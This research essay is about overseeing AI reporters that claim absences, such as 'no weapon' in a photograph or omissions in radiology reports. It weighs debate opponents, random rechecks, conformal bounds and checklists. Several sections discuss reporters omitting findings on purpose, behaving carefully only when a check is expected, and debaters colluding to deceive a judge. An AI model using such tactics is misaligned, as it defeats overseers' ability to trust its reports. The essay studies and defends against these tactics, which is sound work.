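Researchers would start with photographs of several thousand pixels on each side and have people check that no tile contains a weapon. They would then make two versions of each photograph, one with a pistol in a randomly chosen tile and one with a harmless object of similar size in the same place. Without the harmless object, an opponent might learn to spot the traces of editing. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* similarly uses edited images to find out which debaters notice a change and which are hallucinating.

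The reporter claims "none" for both versions. The overseer, who sees only the tile that gets opened, accepts or rejects the claim. The experiment should compare four ways of choosing that tile:

- The reporter chooses it, as in consultancy.
- Software picks it at random.
- A second searcher, with no reward for disagreeing, names its most suspicious tile.
- An opponent, rewarded for refuting the claim, names a tile or passes.

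The second searcher and the opponent should start from the same model and get the same amount of training and computation. Otherwise, a better result for the opponent could come from a longer search rather than from the reward.

The test needs to vary the size of the item, the strength of the opponent, and how much training the opponent shares with the reporter. Item size could range, for instance, from 10 to 160 pixels, so that the test includes difficult cases and not just items that everyone can see. The opponent's strength can be varied by changing the model and the number of tiles it may examine. To vary shared training, the opponent could be a copy of the reporter, a model from the same family, a model from another developer, or a specialised detector.

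Researchers should report the results separately for pistols that the reporter would have found and those it really missed. If the reporter normally finds 90% of the pistols, an opponent could find 90% of the whole set without finding any that the reporter missed.

For each condition, the researchers would measure the hit rate *h*, the share *v* of pistols that the overseer recognises in the opened tile, and the share *f* of true claims that the overseer wrongly rejects. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because an overseer who accepts every claim is nearly always right when weapons are rare. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues more generally that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for such protocols, and proposes the *agent score difference*, which compares what honest and dishonest agents earn. If a reporter earns one point whenever the overseer accepts its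 claim, a true "none" earns 1 − f on average and a false one earns 1 − h · v, so the difference is

h · v − f

It is zero for an overseer who accepts everything and also for one who rejects everything.

Measuring a hit rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most 385 false claims. Testing five item sizes would therefore take about 1,900 photographs with a pistol, and every opponent could use the same ones. The separate figure for pistols the reporter missed would take more photographs, because each size needs 385 missed pistols.

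The most informative comparison would be between the number of missed pistols the opponent finds and the number the second searcher finds. If the opponent finds clearly more, the reward is having the effect that supporters of debate expect. If the two find about the same number, debate about absences amounts to a second search, and an overseer would do better to look for a searcher with different blind spots.

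## Are omissions accidental or chosen?

An experiment that places pistols in randomly chosen tiles of a photograph measures how often a reporter misses them by accident. Outside the experiment, somebody may choose which photograph the reporter receives, or the reporter may leave out a pistol it saw. The overseer receives "no weapon" in all cases, but the measured miss rate applies only to accidental misses.

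### How rarity flatters a clear report

Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a weapon, and the reporter misses 10% of weapons and never raises a false alarm. In a million photographs, 100 show a weapon. The reporter finds 90 of these and reports no weapon in the other 999,910 photographs, ten of which do show one. So about one in 100,000 reports of no weapon is wrong.

This sounds like an excellent search, but a reporter that answered "none" a million times without looking would be wrong only once in 10,000. Rarity alone makes 99.99% of the clear reports correct, and the search raises that to 99.999%. With the same search, the chance of a weapon after "none" depends heavily on how likely one was beforehand:

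| Chance of a weapon before the report | Chance after "none" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% |

An overseer who has received a tip-off about a particular photograph should use the last row, however good the average looks.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is also very hard to confirm by rechecking. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 rechecks without a miss. If a model does the rechecking, its false alarms will far outnumber the real misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models to label content, calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Among the reporter's clear photographs, the same rate would produce about 100 false detections for every real miss, so a person would have to look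 at the crops before counting any misses. It is more practical to measure the miss rate on photographs with weapons and estimate separately how common weapons are.

### People miss more when targets are rare

The calculation assumes that the miss rate stays at 10% however rare weapons are, but human searchers miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% for that reason alone. The paper combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare.

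Their analysis separates a searcher's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other things, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the searcher requires before answering "present". When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80), but sensitivity didn't measurably change. In the usual model with normal distributions, a stricter criterion alone could take a searcher from 10% misses and 10% false alarms to 35% misses and 1.5% false alarms. Raising a detector's threshold also increases misses and reduces false alarms.

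The true shift may be smaller than reported, because small studies found the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and many workplaces don't provide that feedback. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, so they provide little evidence about targets as rare as 1 in 10,000.

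Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer only to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The comparison isn't perfect, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. But if it is roughly right, a test in which half the cases are positive can understate the miss rate in practice by a factor of 2.5. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a weapon, a miss rate of 30% instead of 12% would raise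 the share of "clear" reports that are wrong from 1.2 to 3 in 100,000, which hardly anyone would notice.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed, including showing searchers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet. Adding extra displays with known targets, followed by feedback, helped people find the rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the rare one. Planting pistols may therefore make a human searcher better at finding pistols without helping much with knives, and the measured miss rate would then be too low for kinds of item that nobody planted.

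### Do models have the same problem?

A model that receives each photograph in a separate call can't tell that the last thousand were empty, so it can't start to require more evidence before reporting a target as a shift goes on. People miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, according to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), and this doesn't happen to a model. But training, or other material in the prompt, could still lead a model to require strong evidence before it reports a target.

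The closest test seems to be on text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, the models found a larger share of the harmful sentences. They found even more when given each sentence separately, but also flagged many harmless ones. This resembles the human effect and gives some reason to ask about each tile in a separate call, though the models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and the test used no images.

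*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models on pictures in which a target letter might be hidden, such as a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Nearly all the errors were misses, although half the displays had a target, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rare targets. With 32 letters, two weaker models did no better than chance, while the strongest got 98% right. Wick also counted the tokens that models used for reasoning. For each extra letter, people take almost three times as long when the target is absent as when it is present, because they have to check more of the display. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 2.9 more tokens per extra letter when the target was absent and 5.0 more when it was present. But in a version without colour, it used more when the target was absent, so the pattern may depend on the task.

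Models can also do badly on things that were rare in their training data. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), the average accuracy of ten vision-language models fell from 73% on images of typical anatomy to 34% on rare variants. A reporter could do equally badly on an unusual type of weapon, even if it appeared often in the overseer's photographs.

### When somebody chooses the photograph

A conformal guarantee limits the miss rate for a new photograph if that photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses exchangeability in a single step, to show that after adding the new photograph to the 999 from the earlier example, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

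If somebody picks the new photograph because the reporter tends to fail on such pictures, it is no longer equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The reporter could miss every photograph chosen this way, even though the calibration was done correctly. When someone can choose the photograph, an overseer needs to know the highest miss rate among that person's options. If the reporter misses 5% of weapons overall but 20% of knives, and the person knows this, that rate is at least 20%.

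Conditions can also change without anyone choosing, as when Taylor's detector went from clear days to nights. If the testers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it with weights. Let w(x) be how many times as common photographs like *x* are among the new cases as in the calibration set. The testers choose the smallest λ for which

[Σ w(x_i) · L_i(λ) + w(x) · B] / [Σ w(x_i) + w(x)] ≤ α

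where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration photograph x_i, and *x* is the new photograph.

Suppose 900 of the 999 calibration photographs were taken by day and 99 at night, but half of the new ones were taken at night. The unweighted rule allows 49 misses, which might be 18 by day and 31 at night. The reporter would then miss 2% of weapons by day and 31% at night, or about 17% of those in the new photographs. With weights, each night photograph counts about nine times as much as a daytime one. If the reporter misses 18 weapons by day, the weighted rule for a new night photograph allows only six misses at night.

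Weighting has three requirements. The testers must know the weights or estimate them from new photographs, which needn't be labelled. Every kind of new photograph must be possible in the calibration set. And a given picture must be as likely to show a weapon as before, which would no longer be true if people started using a weapon that looks like an umbrella.

Calibrating separately for each condition avoids the weights but requires knowing which condition applies. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image, but they report that this did not isolate fog, the condition in which their single threshold failed.

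For shifts of any kind, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + B · Σ TV_i

where TV_i, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions of calibration photograph *i* and the new photograph give to any event. The distances add up, so with 999 photographs, a distance of only 0.1% each makes the bound useless. A simpler argument does better if the calibration photographs are independent draws from one source and the new one comes independently from another. At any fixed threshold, the miss rates for the two sources differ by at most the distance between them, so the limit rises only from 5% to 5.1%. But if someone always picks a kind of photograph that makes up 1% of the calibration source, the distance is at least 99%, and this bound is useless too.

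Another version covers an adversary who can alter a photograph only within known limits. For each calibration photograph, the testers use the worst loss that any permitted alteration could cause. This gives a guarantee against deliberate interference, but only if the testers can compute that worst loss and the photographs were exchangeable before anyone altered them.

### When the reporter chooses what to leave out

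If a reporter sees twelve bags and lists eleven, all eleven pointers are correct. The list's recall is 92% whether the missing bag is unimportant or is the one the overseer most needed to know about. An honest reporter might leave out either kind of bag, but a reporter with a motive would leave out the one that matters.

A reporter can omit things selectively without planning to. If training penalises only the errors that an overseer can catch, it penalises false items but not omissions. A model could then learn to leave out whatever tends to get its reports rejected. Neither calibration nor any other test record protects against this.

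**Scanning** requires an honest answer for each tile. A separate model with no stake in the result can give those answers, though it may miss more by accident. If the reporter gives them instead, the overseer can open some tiles at random afterwards. Opening eight of the 80 tiles has only a 10% chance of exposing a lie about one tile. But if the reporter lies about one tile in each of 100 photographs, the same check on each one will almost certainly expose at least one lie.

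A second search requires a searcher without the first one's motive for omitting things, and having different blind spots doesn't guarantee that. Two models from different developers might fail on different pictures but still have learned to avoid the same unwelcome findings. The estimated total would then be too low, as it is when searchers share a blind spot. But if even one searcher reports the weapon, the reports no longer agree.

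**Random rechecks** keep their guarantee if the overseer draws the sample after the reporter has committed to its answers. The hypergeometric bound holds whatever the reason a report is wrong, and a reporter that doesn't know which photographs will be in the sample can't be honest about only those. But the bound limits the number of wrong reports, not the harm they do. If one of 10,000 cleared photographs shows a weapon, a recheck of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

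**Debate** requires an opponent that doesn't cooperate with the reporter. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found in text debates on one set of questions that judges did better as they became more capable, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. They note that this assumes the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced ones might collaborate to deceive the judge. If the opponent stays silent about a share *c* of the omissions it could expose, the share of false claims that the overseer catches falls from *h* · *v* to

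(1 − c) · h · v

If *h* and *v* are 95% and *c* is 50%, the result is 45% instead of 90%. If *c* is 100%, a pass carries no information, even from an opponent that finds every weapon.

A reward for winning discourages cooperation within one debate, since the opponent loses points by staying silent. The reward may be less effective if the two models are copies of each other or can return favours in later debates. Choosing an opponent from another developer seems sensible for this reason as well, but it doesn't rule out cooperation.

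### Evidence that would tell accident from choice

One test is to show the reporter a crop of the object it left out, such as a pistol. If it can't recognise the object even in the crop, the omission was probably accidental. If it can, the omission may still have been accidental, since SAM 3 often located objects and still answered "none", and nobody suspects it of hiding them.

A gap in miss rate between tests and normal use is ambiguous too. It could mean that the reporter is careful only when it expects a check, but the radiologists showed a gap of 18 percentage points without hiding anything. Researchers would therefore have to vary how common weapons are separately from whether the reporter has reason to think someone will check. If the miss rate changes only with how common weapons are, that suggests a shift in criterion. If it changes with the reason to expect a check, while weapons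 stay equally common, that is much better evidence of choice.

They could also keep the photographs the same and change what the reporter stands to gain or lose by mentioning the weapon. Even honest searchers respond to incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect in people. An increase in misses would suggest that the omissions were chosen if it occurred only for items whose disclosure would hurt the reporter, and not for other equally visible items. About 200 photographs of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%.

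Such tests work best when researchers are looking for a particular motive. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) had language models judge whether other models' answers contained hidden intentions. Many judges missed a large share of the cases when they didn't know which category to look for, and most of their flags were false alarms when hidden intentions were rare.

Evidence of chosen photographs would come from random rechecks of real cases. If the reporter misses 5% of weapons in calibration but the rechecks suggest it misses 20% in real cases, either the new photographs aren't exchangeable with the old ones or the reporter is behaving differently. The overseer could then give the missed photographs to a fresh copy of the reporter that has nothing to gain from omissions. If the copy misses the same weapons, the photographs are probably the cause, and the overseer can check whether they come from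 a few senders. If the copy finds the weapons, the original reporter is the more likely cause.

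## Is it settled in advance what the search is for?

People have to decide that something belonged in a report before they can ask whether the reporter left it out by accident or on purpose. With a claim like "no weapon present", this is mostly settled in advance, because the reporter, the overseer and any opponent know what to look for. But nobody can list beforehand everything that would make "there is nothing else important in the hall" false.

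Recall cannot be calculated until somebody says what is relevant. Suppose a report on the hall mentions 9 of the 12 bags, all three doors, and neither of the two cables lying across the floor. For someone looking for lost luggage, its recall is 75%. For someone checking the escape routes, who cares about doors and cables, it is 60%. For someone who cares about bags, doors and cables, it is 71%.

Even "weapon" has unclear cases, such as a caterer's knife or a toy pistol. An overseer can settle these with a longer definition, but no definition of "important" would cover every photograph.

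### Disputes about ordinary labels

People disagree about what counts even when they label everyday objects. Andéol and colleagues looked at photographs in which their calibrated detector had failed, and traced two failures to the labels. One photograph showed books, which the collection's annotators sometimes marked one by one and sometimes as a block. In the other, an annotator had labelled a statue as a person.

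If a detector draws one box around 20 books on a shelf, its recall is 100% when the books are labelled as a single block and 5% when they are labelled separately. Andéol and colleagues call such cases perceived failures that aren't necessarily real ones. Their detector had also learned the annotators' habit of boxing groups. In a picture of two zebras, it drew a box around each animal and a third box around both that matched no label.

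Calibration treats every label as correct. If 3% of the calibration photographs labelled "person" show only a statue, and the detector rightly ignores statues, the testers must loosen the threshold until the detector reports most of those statues to reach a 1% miss rate. Andéol and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels can require arbitrarily large corrections, which would make the output useless.

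### When nobody has checked

Sometimes an image has no label for an object because nobody checked for it. *LVIS* (2019) describes a collection of images with so many categories that checking every image for every category would be impractical. Each category therefore has a positive set of images, in which annotators have marked every example, and a negative set, which contains no examples. A detector's score for "umbrella" depends only on those two sets, and an umbrella reported in any other image counts as neither right nor wrong. The detector doesn't have access to the set assignments, so it has to search every image for every category.

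If nobody checked an image for a category of object, a missing label doesn't show that the object is absent. *TAPe+ML v3.5* (2026), which describes a compact vision system, gives this as the reason for taking only positive examples from LVIS. The system's negative examples came from a different set of labels, which divided each image completely into segments.

Most combinations of image and category remain unchecked in large collections. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports about 9.2 million images and 19,794 categories, which makes about 182 billion combinations. People had checked roughly one in 6,000 of these, and found the category present in about 15 million and absent in about 15 million.

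An answer key therefore needs three values: present, absent and unchecked. If testers marked weapons as absent without checking for them, they would count a correct report of a weapon as a false alarm and wouldn't notice when a report missed one. Similarly, if a report doesn't mention umbrellas, the overseer can't tell whether the reporter looked for them unless the report also lists the categories searched.

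### Negative sentences in radiology reports

Radiologists have to decide, for every report, what to mention. Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024, *PadChest-GR*) built the chest X-ray dataset mentioned earlier by splitting 4,555 reports into single findings, 7,037 positive and 3,422 negative. Radiologists drew boxes on the X-rays for the positive ones.

Of the reports with any negative finding, 84.4% have exactly one, typically equivalent to "no (other) significant findings". For example, one report on an X-ray taken before an operation lists four abnormalities, including a calcified aorta, and then states that there are no other significant findings. A box on the image can support each of the four abnormalities. The last sentence is open-ended because it covers every other possible finding and depends on what the radiologist considered significant.

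Of the positive findings, 11.7% have no box either. The radiologists were told to leave out any box that would cover more than half the image. When two radiologists boxed the same finding, the median overlap was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they often disagreed about its extent.

Annotators following the rules that Bannur and colleagues published with MAIRA-2 also draw no boxes for negative sentences that name a place, such as "Right lung is clear." They must reject a report if it omits critical findings, so the dataset's completeness depends on what they consider critical.

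How the reports are prepared also affects what can count as an omission. Bannur and colleagues had a language model split reports into single findings and drop clinical interpretation. This removed over 96% of mentions of pneumonia, because pneumonia is a conclusion drawn from other findings. A generated report that left it out would usually lose no points for that.

Later systems use boxes differently. *CURE* (2026) can ask its model to locate and describe one anatomical region after another, like a checklist of places. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a language model to insert boxes for the regions mentioned in a written chain of reasoning. A box can show which region a sentence about normal anatomy refers to. But the model is instructed to keep only the most clinically significant box when several would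 appear in a row, so a missing box doesn't mean the reasoning skipped the region.

### What silence means in a report

Radiologists often leave negative findings unstated. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, found that the labels "unmentioned" and "negative" overlapped heavily in an older scheme as a result. Its radiologists therefore record both whether they judge each condition to be present and whether the report mentions it.

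But a report can also leave out something visible. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined X-rays for three findings. In 43.8% of the cases where at least one of them thought the heart was definitely or probably enlarged, the original report didn't mention it. The figure might be lower if both had to agree, and some of the original radiologists may have seen the enlargement and thought it not worth reporting. Whatever the reason for the omission, a model trained on these reports would learn to leave the finding out too.

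Radiologists also differ in how much they write. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) contrasts an exhaustive style with a minimal one that leaves out some normal findings. In its example, both versions mention the only abnormality, a hardened aorta. The exhaustive version can be split into nine single findings. The minimal version leaves out at least two of them, normal lung volumes and normal blood vessels, so if the exhaustive version were the answer key, the minimal version's recall would be at most 78%.

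Automated judges can also have trouble when a record doesn't mention a finding. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), models write a record of what an X-ray shows, and a judge uses it to accept or reject sentences from a report. In one example, the record didn't mention pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but stated that no other abnormality was visible. Two judges still rejected a sentence denying an effusion, and both accepted it once the record stated that effusion was absent. The example was selected, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

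### Do experts agree on which omissions matter?

Bannur and colleagues measure recall with RadFact, which gives every sentence in the radiologist's report the same weight. Zhang and colleagues also adopted it. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact doesn't account for how clinically significant an error is, and their small review shows why this matters.

A radiologist corrected 20 of MAIRA-2's reports. Of the 25 corrections, 15 were for omissions, and the radiologist rated each by its likely effect on treatment. Two omissions were significant, seven were minor, and six had no implications. One significant omission was a pair of rib fractures, which explained the chest pain that had prompted the X-ray. The six with no implications included a mild curvature of the spine and two statements that the patient had no pleural effusion. If the answer key included all the omitted sentences,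 RadFact would count the fractures and the curved spine equally.

Other measures try to account for importance. GREEN has a language model count clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, including findings missing from the generated report. But its instructions, as reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), also limit the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports, which would exclude every omission if taken literally.

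Separating errors by importance helps only if experts agree on which ones matter, and their agreement seems to be moderate at best. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports. Of the errors and omissions they flagged, about 80% in AI-generated reports and 85% in the original reports were flagged by only one radiologist. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists judged omissions against the X-ray instead of another report. The rank correlation between their comparisons of human and generated reports was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists gave generated reports the same risk grade 55% of the time.

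These figures could reflect different standards, but a radiologist may also fail to flag an omission because they didn't notice it. Experts agree more when they only have to judge something already in front of them. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) had readers compare a trainee's report with a senior colleague's. Their agreement on whether the findings were inconsistent was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The study doesn't report omissions separately.

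Even then, it is harder to agree on how important something is than on whether it exists. *RadMatch* (2026) compares two reports finding by finding, and radiologists reviewed its decisions one at a time. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, which included false findings as well as omissions, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 errors it had called significant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of written clinical notes, a clinician graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two language models had already agreed on a grade for each fact. The clinician gave the same grade to 14 facts and was one grade away on the other six, which included four of the seven that the models had considered critical and the clinician graded as supporting.

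A useful experiment would be to show each radiologist the omissions that only their colleagues had flagged. If the radiologists accepted most of these, the low agreement would mainly come from differences in what they notice, and a second search or an opponent could help a great deal. If they rejected most of them, the radiologists would have different standards, and more searching wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

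### Checklists

The simplest way to make an open-ended claim testable is to replace it with a list of named absences. Instead of reporting "nothing important", the reporter would state that there is no weapon, no fire, no blocked exit, and so on. Each item can then have its own training examples, scan and miss rate.

The cost is that the list may lack something important. Let *c* be the share of important things that fall under an item on the list, and *m* the miss rate for those. If the reporter mentions nothing else, its recall for important things is

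c · (1 − m)

With *c* at 90% and *m* at 5%, this is 85.5%. Better searching can raise it to 90% but no further.

PadChest-GR shows how much a reasonable list can leave out. To choose a balanced sample of X-rays, Coelho de Castro and colleagues listed 24 main categories of common and clinically relevant findings. Yet 1,956 of the 7,037 positive findings, or 28%, fell outside them. Many of these were minor, but they also included pneumothorax, which appeared in only ten images. The team had put categories found in less than 1% of cases into "Other". That was fine for sampling, and the radiologists still boxed these findings, but a checklist for reports would need to include rare conditions that could do serious harm.

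Requiring an answer for every item can also produce wrong answers. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings* penalised its models for leaving items out. The models then stated something about every item, but did not measurably improve at telling present findings from absent ones. On 149 X-rays whose reports denied a finding, one penalised model marked that finding present 46.3% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a version without the penalty.

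### Searches and bounds without a fixed target

A scan can check each tile for anything important, but what counts as important may depend on facts outside the photograph. A suitcase matters more if its owner has left, and the rib fractures mattered more because the patient had chest pain. The readers of the tiles would therefore need to know the purpose of the search, not just have an overview of the photograph.

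Differences in standards also undermine the estimate from two independent searches. If each searcher lists 20 important things and only four are on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates a total of 100. That would be alarming if both were looking for the same things, but it is meaningless if one listed safety hazards and the other valuables.

A statistical bound needs labels that mark which omissions count. Testers could weight each thing in the calibration photographs by importance and define the loss as the weight of the missed things divided by the total weight. This loss stays between 0 and 1 and never rises as the report gets longer, so conformal risk control applies. But the guarantee would depend on the testers' judgment of what is important. If an overseer cares about something the testers gave no weight, the reporter could omit it every time without affecting the bound.

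### An opponent can go beyond the list

An opponent can point to a cable across the floor even if nobody listed cables as something to look for, and the overseer can open the tile and see it. This is an advantage over checklists and calibrated bounds, but the overseer then has to decide whether the report should have mentioned the cable.

Every report leaves something out, so an opponent always has something to point to. Suppose an honest report omits 50 trivial details, and the overseer has a 2% chance of wrongly judging each one important. If these errors are independent and the opponent can predict them, the opponent can defeat the report 64% of the time. The reporter could argue that the detail doesn't matter, but the overseer would then have to judge an argument, which is harder than recognising a pistol in a cropped image.

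Several rules could reduce the problem. The overseer could say before the debate what would make an omission important, for instance that knowing about it would change a decision. The radiologist who reviewed MAIRA-2 used a standard of this kind, based on the consequences for the patient. The opponent could lose points for an objection that fails, as in the debate about weapons. When an objection succeeds, the overseer could add the missing item and reduce the reporter's reward according to its importance, instead of rejecting the whole report, so that a mistaken judgement about a cable would do little harm.

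The overseer could also add each accepted objection to a checklist. Later reports would have to mention any cables or state that there are none, and testers could measure how often the reporter misses them. The overseer would still need the opponent to notice new kinds of omission, and would still have to judge whether they matter.
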